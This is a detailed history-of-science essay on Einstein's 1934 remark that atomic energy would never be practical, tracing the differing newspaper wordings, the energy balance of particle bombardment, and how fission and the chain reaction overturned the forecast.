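# Einstein's 1934 dismissal of atomic energy as an expert forecasting error

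## What Einstein said in Pittsburgh in December 1934

On 28 December 1934, Albert Einstein told reporters in Pittsburgh that he was nearly sure nobody would ever turn matter into energy for practical purposes. He was discussing atomic energy (now more often called nuclear energy), which is released when the nuclei of atoms change. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium into two large parts. By the summer of 1945, the United States had running reactors and had exploded atomic bombs.

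People still quote the remark, mostly in lists of failed predictions, as a case of expert dismissal, a confident statement by a recognised expert that a technology will not arrive, or not for a very long time. It is an unusually good example because Einstein himself had supplied the equation for how much energy was available. Writers on artificial intelligence also cite it as a warning that a technology can arrive soon after a leading scientist has ruled it out. But several versions of the remark circulate, and they don't all mean the same thing.

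### The nucleus and the equation

An atom has a tiny, dense nucleus of protons and neutrons surrounded by a cloud of electrons. The nucleus holds more than 99.9 per cent of the atom's mass. Burning coal or setting off dynamite rearranges only the electrons. A change in the nucleus can involve roughly a million times more energy per atom, which is why physicists and newspapers of the 1930s found the idea of tapping that energy so attractive.

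Einstein's equation dates from 1905. In its first form, reproduced on Wikiquote's page *Albert Einstein*, a body that gives off energy L as radiation loses mass equal to L/c², where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. Rearranged, this is E = mc². Because c² is so large, one gram of matter corresponds to roughly 90 trillion joules, or 25 million kilowatt-hours. The Brooklyn Times Union (1934) gave the example of the sun, which on this theory loses about four million tons of mass every second.

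E = mc² applies to every process that releases energy, including a coal fire, which turns less than a billionth of the fuel's mass into heat. Anyone who knows how much mass disappears in a process can calculate the energy released. But the equation can't be used to determine which processes exist, how to start one, or whether starting one takes more energy than it releases. A physicist could therefore be certain of the equation and still doubt that atomic power would ever come. In Pittsburgh, Einstein argued for the equation and expressed that doubt on the same day.

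### The lecture

Einstein had come to Pittsburgh to give the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture, an annual honour of the American Mathematical Society, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University). He had settled in Princeton in October 1933, after Hitler came to power, and the lecture was one of his first public appearances as an immigrant. The fullest scholarly account of the visit is *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence* (2007), by the historian David Topper and the physicist Dwight Vincent. They worked from photographs, newspapers and the papers of Leon Watters, the friend who travelled with Einstein.

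According to Time's *Einstein in English*, five thousand people asked for tickets, but Einstein refused to speak to more than four hundred on the ground that no more would understand. Topper and Vincent put the audience at 400 to 450 and say police held back as many as 3,000 others. Philip Morrison, a physics undergraduate who would help assemble the first atomic bomb a little over ten years later, was among those who got in without a ticket. He climbed the scaffolding above the stage and could see only the top of Einstein's head.

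The title promised "an elementary proof" that mass and energy are equivalent. Einstein's 1905 proof had used laws of electromagnetism, and he told the reporters that physicists had since questioned some of those laws. He wanted a proof that didn't need them, so he based the new one on collisions between particles. Topper and Vincent reconstructed the argument from his two blackboards, on which he had set c equal to 1 to keep the formulas short. Here γ stands for 1/√(1 − u²), where u is a particle's speed.

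The first blackboard dealt with two identical particles that bounce off each other without losing kinetic energy. If momentum and energy are to be conserved for every observer in uniform motion, a particle of mass m must have momentum mγu and energy E₀ + m(γ − 1). E₀ is the particle's rest energy, the energy it has when it is not moving. At this stage E₀ could be any constant, and Einstein had to relate it to the mass on the second blackboard.

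For that Einstein let the particles collide inelastically, so that some of their energy of motion goes inside them and their masses may change. Put a bar over every quantity after the collision. For an observer who sees the particles approach with equal and opposite velocities, conservation of energy gives, for each particle,

E₀ + m(γ − 1) = Ē₀ + m̄(γ̄ − 1).

A second observer, moving relative to the first, obtains a similar equation with different speeds in it. Subtracting one from the other leaves mγ = m̄γ̄, and putting this back into the line above leaves

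Ē₀ − E₀ = m̄ − m.

When the rest mass changes, the rest energy changes by the same amount. Einstein concluded that rest energy is proportional to mass in general. On the right-hand board he wrote E₀ = m, which is E₀ = mc² in ordinary units.

The proof is well reasoned, but it has no bearing on whether atomic energy could run a power station. It assumes idealized particles that can gain or lose mass, and leaves open what kind of collision would make a real nucleus do so, or how often. Einstein gave his opinion on that separately, in answer to a reporter.

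### The news conference

Sources disagree about whether Einstein met the reporters before or after his lecture. Carnegie Mellon University's *Einstein's Visit Created Iconic Image, Sparked Student To Become Influential Scientist* (2016) places the press conference after the lecture. Topper and Vincent place it on the Friday morning, and newspapers from 1934 support them. The Times Union of 28 December reported that the interview had taken place and that the lecture would be at 4:30 that afternoon. The Pittsburgh Sun-Telegraph put the atomic-energy remark in a front-page headline the same day, and Time also puts the interview first. Einstein was therefore answering questions from reporters who had not yet heard the lecture.

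The National Association of Science Writers had asked for the meeting, which took place in the living room of Nathaniel Spear, a furniture merchant. Watters recalled Einstein as "in a jolly mood". Time's reporter thought Einstein understood the questions perfectly and seldom had trouble answering, though he sometimes had to search for an English word.

Atomic energy was one of several topics Einstein discussed with the reporters. He said, when asked about his search for a unified field theory, a single theory to cover gravitation and electromagnetism, that the probability of finding an answer was very small. He expected physics to return to strict cause and effect, though he admitted that most physicists disagreed. He also said that the universe might be infinite after all, and several papers treated this as the main news. The Times Union based its headline on it, as did the Jewish Telegraphic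 Agency with *Einstein Hints at Vital Revision of His Famed Relativity Theory*. The next morning's New York Times apparently led its report with the new proof, judging by the headline in a newspaper dealer's listing, *Albert Einstein's E = mc2*. Time's long account of the visit omits the atomic-energy remark.

Einstein's famous dismissal was a short spoken answer, in his second language, during a relaxed conversation that covered most of physics. The question was not new to him, since he had written about new sources of energy in 1920, but his answer doesn't warrant as close a reading as a sentence he had drafted for print.

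### The surviving wordings

The Times Union published the earliest account that can be read in full, within hours of Einstein's remarks. A reporter asked if science might some day turn matter into energy on a practical scale. Einstein smiled and said he thought not. He said he was no prophet, in science or anything else. He then called himself "absolutely sure", corrected this to "nearly sure", and gave his forecast: "it will not be possible to convert matter into energy for practical purposes." The newspaper prints this as direct speech.

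Einstein's reason was that the only known method, bombardment, depended on very rare direct hits. Experimenters fired particles at a target, but atoms are so small that only a few particles struck nuclei and changed them, and only those hits released energy. Einstein compared the method to shooting birds in the dark in a country that has few of them.

Two weeks later, on 12 January 1935, the weekly Literary Digest printed nearly the same thing, and Topper and Vincent quote this version. In it Einstein feels "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure", and the claim about practical purposes follows in identical words. The Digest adds a sentence in which he says that one has to spend a lot of energy to get any "out of the molecule", and that the rest is lost. "Molecule" is an odd word for a physicist who means the nucleus. It may be Einstein's slip or a reporter's, but either way it suggests that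 the text is not an exact transcript. The two versions agree on everything that matters: the disclaimer about prophecy, the correction from "absolutely" to "nearly", the restriction to practical use, and the remark about birds.

The headlines left out Einstein's "nearly". The Sun-Telegraph announced on 28 December that man can't harness the atom as a source of energy, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette followed on the 29th with "Atom energy hope is spiked by Einstein". The hedge was sometimes missing from the quotation as well. In New Zealand, Evening Star's *Einstein's Theory* (1935), printed on 28 February from a New York dispatch of 7 January, keeps his remark about birds but omits "nearly", quoting him as saying "I am no prophet, but I feel it is impossible".

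One report, the Hongkong Telegraph's *Einstein Makes It Clear* (1935), gives nearly the opposite account to the Times Union's. It ran in February, but it describes scientists discussing the lecture "to-day", so someone probably wrote it in Pittsburgh during the meeting. It says that Einstein, like most leading physicists, did not believe that *all* the energy in matter could ever serve as power, but did not think it impossible that research then beginning would put "useful fractions" of it to work. In this account, Einstein also used the birds to make a different point, about prediction in general.

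The Times Union's same-day direct quotation, which includes a matching reason, seems to me much better evidence than this passage. The passage is a paraphrase, and the writer may have credited Einstein with the general opinion of the scientists at the meeting. The bird image also fits bombardment better, because the targets there really are few and invisible, and the other three texts all use it that way.

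 Even so, the conflict is a reason not to lean hard on the exact degree of confidence in any one version.

The best-known wording today, "There is not the slightest indication that [nuclear energy] will ever be obtainable", appears in none of these reports. A second sentence adds that the atom "would have to be shattered at will". Many lists date the quotation to 1932 without a source. Wikiquote's page *Albert Einstein* credits it to the Post-Gazette of 29 December 1934, under the "spiked" headline and a subheading that calls efforts to release the force fruitless.

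That credit is plausible. Topper and Vincent independently confirm the headline, the date and the front page, and the sentiment fits the occasion. It is still unverified whether the Post-Gazette printed the two sentences as Einstein's direct speech, as its reporter's paraphrase, or at all. The square brackets show that somebody has replaced at least one word of the original. No known printing supports the 1932 date, which may be a mistake that one list copied from another. Even without the Post-Gazette's text, we know that Einstein answered a question about atomic energy in the negative that morning, and that at least two publications quoted him as "nearly" sure in the following fortnight.

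The difference between the wordings matters to whether the remark counts as a forecasting error. "It will not be possible to convert matter into energy for practical purposes" is a forecast with a clear subject and no time limit, and events proved it wrong. Einstein said he was highly confident of it but not certain, and he had just said that he was no prophet.

"There is not the slightest indication" is, on its face, a description of the evidence available in 1934. If it was accurate then, later discoveries don't make it wrong. Someone could say it and still think there was an even chance of atomic power within a generation. Einstein then specifies what would have to change, which is useful for a sceptic to do, in the sentence about shattering the atom at will.

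The popular version sounds more arrogant to most readers, although it commits Einstein to less than the Times Union's version does. "Not the slightest" sounds absolute, "ever" makes the sentence sound like a prediction, and there is no "nearly" to soften it. The Times Union's words better support the charge of a failed forecast, but anyone who uses them to make that charge has to quote the hedge as well.

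## Why bombarding atoms lost energy, and how fission changed the sum

Einstein's comparison with shooting birds in the dark is an argument about an energy balance. Suppose that firing one particle costs an energy C, that a fraction p of the particles change a nucleus, and that each change releases an energy Q. Each success then costs C/p on average, so bombardment yields a surplus only if

pQ > C.

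E = mc² gives Q but not p, and in the early 1930s experimenters kept finding that p was tiny.

### Splitting lithium

In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton carried out the experiment that most raised hopes of atomic power, at Ernest Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Earlier experimenters had bombarded nuclei with alpha particles, the helium nuclei that radium and similar substances emit. Cockcroft and Walton used protons, which they accelerated with a high voltage.

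Protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged. According to the older physics, a proton would have needed several million electronvolts (MeV) to reach a nucleus. A proton gains one MeV when accelerated through a million volts. In 1928 George Gamow used the new quantum mechanics to explain how alpha particles escape from radioactive nuclei through an electrical barrier they lack the energy to get over. Cockcroft saw that this should also work in reverse, with a few protons accelerated through a few hundred thousand volts leaking into a light nucleus.

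The machine took about three years to build. In *Recollections of Nuclear Physics in the Early Nineteen Thirties*, Walton (1982) describes running it up to about 400,000 volts on the morning of 14 April 1932, crawling across the floor to stay clear of the high voltage, and looking through a microscope at a fluorescent screen. He saw tiny flashes, which Rutherford recognised as the marks of alpha particles. Linda Hall Library explains that lithium, with atomic weight 7, absorbs a proton of weight 1 and breaks into two helium nuclei of weight 4 each. To check that the helium nuclei came in pairs, Cockcroft and Walton watched opposite sides of a thin target and marked a moving tape at every flash. Their marks coincided more often than expected by chance.

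On modern values, a lithium atom and a hydrogen atom together weigh 8.0238 atomic mass units, and the two helium atoms they form weigh 8.0052. The missing 0.0186 units are released as about 17 MeV of energy.

Walton adds that the lithium reaction is visible even below 20,000 volts, so someone could have done the experiment more than a decade earlier. He says no reputable physicist would have tried, because they all knew the barrier was millions of volts high.

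### The balance for protons

The energy gain in the New York Times headline *Atom Torn Apart, Yielding 60% More Energy Than Used* (1932) applied only to the protons that hit their target. The text below the headline reported that the experimenters succeeded only once in 10 million attempts.

Rutherford did the accounting for all of them in *The transformation of energy* (1936), a lecture he gave on 17 January 1936 in honour of James Watt. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, he put the release at some 17 MeV for each lithium nucleus split, and the success rate at one proton in 100 million. With protons of 1 MeV, the balance is:

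- energy in: 100,000,000 × 1 MeV = 100,000,000 MeV
- energy out: 17 MeV

The input is about six million times the output. To break even, one proton in 17 would have to hit.

Rutherford didn't tie his success rate to a particular voltage, so the 1 MeV is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. At 20,000 volts and the same success rate, the energy put in would still be more than 100,000 times the energy released, and Rutherford said that slower protons hit far less often. The protons that miss leave their energy in the target as heat, but electricity can be turned into heat without an accelerator.

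Protons rarely get into a nucleus, for two reasons. Electrical repulsion turns away most of those that approach one. Most never get that close, because they lose a little energy to each electron they disturb in the solid. Within a fraction of a millimetre, a proton is too slow to have any real chance of getting into a nucleus. A higher voltage improves the odds, but it also means that each proton that misses wastes more energy.

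### Neutrons were expensive

James Chadwick identified the neutron at the Cavendish in February 1932. Because it has no charge, nuclei don't repel it, and it loses almost no energy to electrons. In a large enough block of material it bounces from nucleus to nucleus until one absorbs it, so p can be close to 1 for neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome later found that slow neutrons are especially likely to cause reactions.

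The difficulty moved to C, because physicists had to use charged particles to knock neutrons out of nuclei. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) describes Fermi's source as a combination of beryllium and radon, whose alpha particles struck the beryllium. Most of those alpha particles failed for the same reasons that protons did. Very roughly, such a source uses ten thousand alpha particles of about 5 MeV each, or 50,000 MeV in total, to produce one neutron. A heavy nucleus that absorbs the neutron typically releases 6 or 7 MeV. This shortfall is much smaller than the one for protons, but it is still a factor of several thousand.

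Radioactive substances emit alpha particles without any energy input, but only in small numbers. Walton calculated that a helium beam of one microampere, a very weak current, matches the output of about 100 grams of radium. In his 1936 lecture, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities "if only a method could be found" of producing them in quantity using little energy.

### A reaction that supplies its own neutrons

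The argument fails if some reaction absorbs one neutron and releases several. The experimenter then needs to spend energy producing only the first neutron, and the reaction supplies the rest. This is a chain reaction, and its progress depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause.

If k is below 1, a single fission leads on average to

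1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions in total, counting itself. That makes 2 fissions when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A uranium fission releases about 200 MeV, so a neutron that cost 50,000 MeV pays for itself after 250 fissions, which requires a k of 0.996. At k = 1 the series has no finite sum, and the price of the first neutron no longer matters.

Fission was important because of the neutrons it released, more than the amount of energy. Weight for weight, splitting lithium with a proton yields about two and a half times as much energy as splitting uranium. Without those neutrons, fission would have been one more losing reaction, with 50,000 MeV going in and 200 MeV coming out.

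### The discovery of fission

In 1934 Fermi's group began firing neutrons at one element after another, up to uranium, the heaviest then known. They expected uranium to absorb a neutron and turn into a slightly heavier element. The radioactivity they found was more complicated than they expected, but they concluded they had made new elements heavier than uranium, and almost everyone accepted this.

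Physicists believed that a neutron could drive nothing heavier than an alpha particle out of a nucleus. Pearson shows that this belief had strong support from Gamow's theory, which had also encouraged Cockcroft and Walton. Under that theory, if a slow neutron simply knocked a piece out of a uranium nucleus, a split into equal halves would be 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as probable as the ejection of an alpha particle. The calculation was sound, but a neutron doesn't cause fission by knocking a piece out of the nucleus.

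In Berlin in late 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying products of the uranium experiment that they took for radium. Chemists collected such traces by adding barium, which behaves like radium, then separating the two. In December Hahn and Strassmann found that their "radium" would not separate from the barium because it was barium. Uranium has 92 protons and barium 56, so the nucleus had apparently broken in two. In the paper they submitted on 22 December, they wrote that this conclusion "goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and allowed that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

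Hahn had already written to Lise Meitner, the physicist who had worked with him for thirty years until she fled Germany that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, found an explanation while spending Christmas in Sweden. A nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds it together, while the repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. In uranium the two nearly cancel, so a captured neutron can make the drop wobble until it stretches, narrows in the middle and divides. The same repulsion that had kept bombarding protons out of nuclei then drives the halves apart with about 200 MeV of energy.

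Meitner checked the figure against the masses. Together, the two pieces would weigh less than the uranium nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which is equivalent to 200 MeV by E = mc². This account comes from Frisch's memoir, which Bernstein (2019) quotes in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*. Bernstein finds the energy calculation credible, but doubts that Meitner and Frisch worked out the physics of a dividing drop on scraps of paper during a walk in the woods. Frisch went back to Copenhagen and on 13 January 1939 detected the large electrical pulses that the fragments produce.

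### Counting the neutrons

As Bernstein points out, Meitner and Frisch's published letter on fission did not mention the release of neutrons. There was good reason to expect it, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of a uranium nucleus start with too many. In March and April 1939, experimenters in Paris and New York obtained averages of 2 to 3.5 neutrons per fission. Badash and colleagues give the correct value as about 2.5.

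Suppose each fission releases two neutrons and both cause another fission, so k = 2. One fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and the nth generation contains 2ⁿ. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei. Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), which corrects the arithmetic in a wartime lecture for bomb scientists, calculates that 81 generations are needed to split them, since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A lump twenty times as heavy would need only four or five more generations.

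If one neutron started a chain reaction that split every nucleus, the kilogram would release about 80 trillion joules and end up roughly 0.9 grams lighter. Half of the fissions would happen in the last generation and 99.9 per cent in the last ten. A real lump blows apart before all its nuclei have split.

### Getting k above 1

Natural uranium is much less favourable than this example. For every gram of uranium-235, it contains about 140 grams of uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Impurities absorb more, and other neutrons escape through the surface. After the discovery of fission, physicists still did not know whether k could reach 1 in any arrangement of natural uranium.

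In a 1954 talk that the American Institute of Physics later published, Fermi recalled how poor the early measurements were. His group in New York planned to slow the neutrons with graphite, and k depended on the product of three quantities. The best achievable product turned out to be about 1.1. But the group could measure each quantity only to within about 20 per cent, which gave a combined error of around 35 per cent, so they could learn almost nothing from a result of 0.9 or 1.1. Optimists got higher figures than pessimists, and Fermi counted himself among the pessimists.

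They measured the whole product at once by building a large stack of graphite bricks with cans of uranium oxide spread through it, and got 0.87. By the formula above, a fission in such a material would lead to fewer than eight in total, far too few to make up for the energy used to produce a neutron. But the group could identify causes of the 0.13 shortfall from 1, so it got rid of the iron cans, which absorbed neutrons, and looked for purer graphite and uranium.

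The work moved to Chicago in 1942, where Fermi's team built a pile in a squash court under a university stadium. It contained almost 400 tons of graphite, over six tons of uranium metal and 34 tons of uranium oxide. Cadmium rods suppressed the reaction by absorbing neutrons. On the afternoon of 2 December, after George Weil drew the last rod out in stages, Fermi announced that the reaction was sustaining itself. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, k reached 1.0006, and the pile ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt.

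Half a watt is of no practical use, and the pile had no cooling system to let it run at high power. But a shortage of projectiles no longer limited the output. With k even slightly above 1, the number of fissions keeps growing until the operators stop it or conditions in the pile change.

### Einstein's two premises

Einstein was right that bombardment used more energy than it yielded because hits were so rare. That is still true of the reactions physicists knew in 1934, and the neutron alone did not change it. But his forecast also assumed, without saying so, that nobody would find a different kind of reaction. An energy balance can't support that assumption, because it covers only the reactions someone has thought to include.

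The unstated premise was false, and evidence against it already existed when Einstein spoke. Pearson says that by 1933 Werner Heisenberg had established, at least qualitatively, the features of nuclear masses that imply that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy and neutrons. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts that Fermi caused fission when he bombarded uranium in 1934. No one, including Fermi, realised this for almost five years.

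## What Einstein and other physicists believed between 1920 and 1945

Fourteen years before his Pittsburgh remarks, Einstein had been much more hopeful about atomic energy. In July 1920, the newspaper Berliner Tageblatt asked him and five other scientists about new sources of energy. According to the Einstein Papers' *New Sources of Energy*, the newspaper wanted to know what might replace the German coal that France was demanding as reparations. Rutherford had recently reported that alpha particles could knock hydrogen nuclei out of nitrogen.

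Einstein (1920), in *On New Sources of Energy*, called it "not at all unlikely" that this discovery would lead to energy sources of tremendous power. He cautioned that no known fact directly supported the idea yet and that prophecy was extremely difficult. But he wrote that progress might be rapid if the rays that the alpha particles set free could "cause the same effects", which would be a chain reaction.

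Einstein put the idea more vividly to Alexander Moszkowski, a writer who published their talks as *Conversations with Einstein* (1921). He said that someone might start atomic decay deliberately and that nature might then continue it unaided, as a fire spreads from a single spark, but he didn't promise that this would happen. Moszkowski called the chapter "Beyond Our Power", and the Einstein Papers editors note that Einstein had reservations about another Berlin professor's optimism on the subject.

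Part of the change between 1920 and 1934 was justified. The rays in Rutherford's experiment were protons, and physicists had since learned how rarely protons hit a nucleus. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard suggested to Rutherford a chain reaction similar to the one Einstein had imagined. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Szilard later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. Because so few protons hit a nucleus, both reactions would die out at once.

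The discovery of the neutron in 1932 had reopened the question of atomic energy, because nuclei don't repel neutrons. In the surviving reports of his answer in Pittsburgh, Einstein doesn't address the neutron.

### Doubters and optimists

Badash and colleagues collected four decades of scientists' remarks on atomic energy. Leading physicists disagreed about its prospects and gave different reasons for their views.

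Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, dismissed the idea of atomic energy in 1928. Annoyed by talk of scientists accidentally blowing up the globe, he argued from measured atomic masses that only the heaviest, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up. These elements, he said, make up less than one per cent of all matter. Badash and colleagues reply that one per cent of the earth's minable crust is still a great deal, and that Millikan ignored the energy available from joining light nuclei together. The heavy elements he thought too scarce to matter also include uranium, which was later used to release atomic energy.

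Rutherford made the best-known dismissal of atomic energy on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The New York Times reported him as saying that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. With that qualification, the remark correctly described the state of physics in 1933. But the notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote a harsher version from a biography, in which Rutherford says that commercially valuable control of atomic energy is impossible and that "we are not likely ever" to achieve it. As with Einstein's remark, whether Rutherford's was a failed forecast depends on which wording one accepts.

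In private Rutherford was less dismissive. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might some day matter to the nation's defence. Badash and colleagues can't tell whether this was idle talk or a real intuition, though Hankey believed it was the latter. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford publicly acknowledged that atomic energy might become practical if slow neutrons could be produced using little energy, though he still doubted the prospects of bombardment with charged particles.

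The Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's moonshine remark. I. I. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, agreed with him, as did the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind. Ernest Lawrence, who had built the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, was unsure of success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had finished discovering fundamental principles.

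Lawrence had far more authority on this subject than Sheldon, but Sheldon had the better reason for his view. A new principle, not better aim, made bombardment release more energy than it used. Sheldon didn't need to know what that principle would be to see that Rutherford's reasoning hadn't allowed for one.

Scientists still disagreed after Einstein spoke. In 1935 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington, who in 1920 had publicly wondered whether people would one day release this energy, wrote that its practical use could not be "more than a dream for idle moments". The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, receiving a Nobel Prize that year, expected researchers to learn how to set off explosive transformations, "veritable chemical chain reactions". About a month later, Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal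 seems to become".

Of the physicists who doubted atomic energy, Bohr provides the best defence of Einstein's view. He was a leading nuclear theorist with a year more evidence than Einstein, and he gave his opinion in a lecture on what happens when neutrons enter nuclei. He even considered collisions so violent that they might make a whole nucleus explode, but still saw no route to controlled power.

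### The clues available by December 1934

At least three physicists had already thought of the reaction that would solve the energy balance problem. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau put it most clearly. When someone asked him in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that with charged particles it appeared to be. But he said that if anyone finds a reaction that neutrons start and that "releases secondary neutrons, one is all set". The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled this more than forty years later, so hindsight may have influenced the wording.

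In January 1939, the day after detecting fission, John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his laboratory notebook that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "since 1932-35". This entry, too, is a recollection of his earlier thinking.

Szilard left better evidence of what he believed, because he applied for a patent. By his own account, he read Rutherford's remarks in a newspaper in September 1933 and thought about them as he walked through London. While crossing Southampton Row, he realised that a large enough mass of an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. His first application, filed on 12 March 1934, included the idea of a critical size, below which too many neutrons escape for the reaction to continue.

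Szilard wrongly favoured beryllium for a chain reaction, because an error in the published mass of helium made it seem unstable. But a passage he later quoted from his patent application also names uranium and thorium as elements whose nuclei could break up and release energy. He wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, which Weizmann tried but failed to raise. The money might not have brought forward the discovery of fission by four years, since Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and misread the results.

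Einstein could not have read Szilard's chain-reaction patent, which stayed unpublished until 1949. Szilard had been impressed by H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He and Einstein were old friends who held joint patents from their years in Berlin, but Szilard recalled that Einstein first heard of a chain reaction from him in 1939.

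The other clue was published in September 1934, when the German chemist Ida Noddack criticised Fermi's claim to have made an element heavier than uranium. Fermi's group had shown that the new radioactive substance was not one of the elements close to uranium in the periodic table, but Noddack objected that they should have ruled out all the known elements. She suggested that a heavy nucleus struck by a neutron might break into several large pieces. Badash and colleagues overlook her when they write that speculation about splitting heavy elements "seems to have been absent" before 1939.

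Noddack did not test her suggestion, and she offered no theory of how a slow neutron could break up a uranium nucleus. Physicists at the time had strong grounds for thinking it impossible. She also said nothing about released neutrons, so her suggestion alone did not point to a source of power. By December 1934, Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but had not found an element that could sustain one, and nobody is known to have connected his idea with Noddack's suggestion about uranium.

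Even Szilard lost hope. After indium, another promising element, turned out not to release neutrons, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on barium the next day. In late January Szilard cabled the Admiralty, asking it to disregard his letter.

### How opinion changed in 1939

The news of fission changed some minds within hours. Robert Oppenheimer, then at Berkeley, first offered a proof that fission was impossible. When his colleague Luis Alvarez showed him the electrical pulses from splitting uranium, Oppenheimer suggested within minutes that neutrons should come out as well, and was soon talking about power and bombs. Newsweek was slower to change its view, and reprinted Einstein's comparison with shooting birds in the dark to explain why fission would still waste most of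 its neutrons.

Fermi gave the most famous estimate of that winter. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi passed this on, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, and Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

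This is Szilard's version, recorded about twenty years later, and it leaves out what Fermi was doing at the time. Herbert Anderson, then a graduate student in Fermi's laboratory, describes those weeks in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*. Physicists did not yet know whether fission released any neutrons, let alone enough for a chain reaction. Fermi's guess of ten per cent was low, but he still thought the Possibility was worth testing. He raised it at a Washington conference that opened on 26 January, then hurried back to New York, and by 29 January he had given Anderson a list of experiments to do right away.

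Einstein was not following this work closely. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Einstein, 60 Today, at Work on New Physical Theory*, published for his birthday in March 1939, he talks about his search for a unified theory. Biographers also quote him from that birthday as saying that results on splitting the atom did not yet justify expecting practical use of the energy. This was fair in mid-March, when the first measurements of neutrons from fission were just reaching the journals.

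Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove out to Long Island on 16 July to ask Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to help keep the Belgian Congo's uranium out of German hands. Szilard explained how neutrons from fission could sustain a reaction in uranium layered with graphite. According to *The Letter*, part of Walter Isaacson's biography, Einstein interrupted with "I never thought of that!" He asked questions for about fifteen minutes and understood the implications.

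The remark is odd because Einstein had spoken in 1920 of a fire spreading from a spark. He may have forgotten the idea, or he may have meant the particular arrangement of uranium and graphite. Either way, he had not kept watching for a reaction that would fit the general possibility he had described.

The request to Belgium grew into a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. After talking to Einstein, Szilard drafted a long and a short version, and Einstein preferred the long one. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Albert Einstein Quotes*, Einstein expected uranium to become an important source of energy "in the immediate future" and wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now seemed "almost certain". He considered powerful bombs conceivable but "much less certain", and thought they might be too heavy to carry by air.

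Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, drove Szilard to the meeting where Einstein signed the letter. According to the Academy of Achievement, Teller recalled that Einstein made one comment, that this would be the first time people got energy directly from the nucleus, without the sun in between. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to the White House on 11 October, and Roosevelt (1939) replied in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* that he had set up a board to investigate.

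In less than five years Einstein had gone from nearly sure that atomic energy would never be practical to almost certain that it soon could be. The discovery of fission justified a large change of mind, but the measurements did not yet support being "almost certain". Szilard's confidence in graphite rested on simple calculations from early July, which Fermi was unenthusiastic about. The Chicago pile settled the question more than three years later. Einstein's new forecast was right, and few people have criticized its confidence.

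### Einstein's own explanation

Einstein described his part in the development of atomic energy in an article for the November 1945 Atlantic Monthly, three months after Hiroshima. The New Zealand Herald reprinted it on 31 October as *Control of Atomic Bomb*. In it, Einstein denies being the father of atomic energy and calls his part "quite indirect". He says he did not foresee its release in his lifetime and believed only that it was "theoretically possible". He adds that the accidental discovery of a chain reaction, which he could not have predicted, made it practical. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reports that Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the article, so the phrasing may not be entirely Einstein's.

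In this account, Einstein admits that he didn't see atomic energy coming, but he presents his forecast more favorably than the newspapers of 1934 did. "Not in my time" is a weaker claim than "it will not be possible", and only the stronger one appears in the Times Union. He also credits Hahn with discovering the chain reaction, when Hahn had discovered fission. The distinction matters because nobody could have expected Einstein to predict fission, whereas he had described the chain reaction himself.

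His forecasts in the same article are more careful. He says that atomic energy cannot yet run a car or an aeroplane, and that it no doubt will, but nobody can say when. He doesn't expect atomic energy to be a great boon for a long time.

### Whether he should have known better

Einstein was right about every method known in 1934, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to predict fission. Even Fermi had missed it in his own experiment, and Noddack's suggestion had persuaded almost nobody. Bohr remained pessimistic after another year of research, and Szilard, who had more faith in atomic energy than anyone, gave up the day before the decisive paper went to the journal.

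But Einstein didn't need to predict it to be less sure. He only had to ask what would make his conclusion false, and he had answered that question in 1920. Landau gave the updated answer in the same year as the Pittsburgh interview, if Peierls remembered correctly. In both answers, atomic energy is out of reach unless one reaction can set off the next. A forecaster then has to estimate how likely it is that someone will find such a reaction, and the failure of bombardment is very weak evidence about that.

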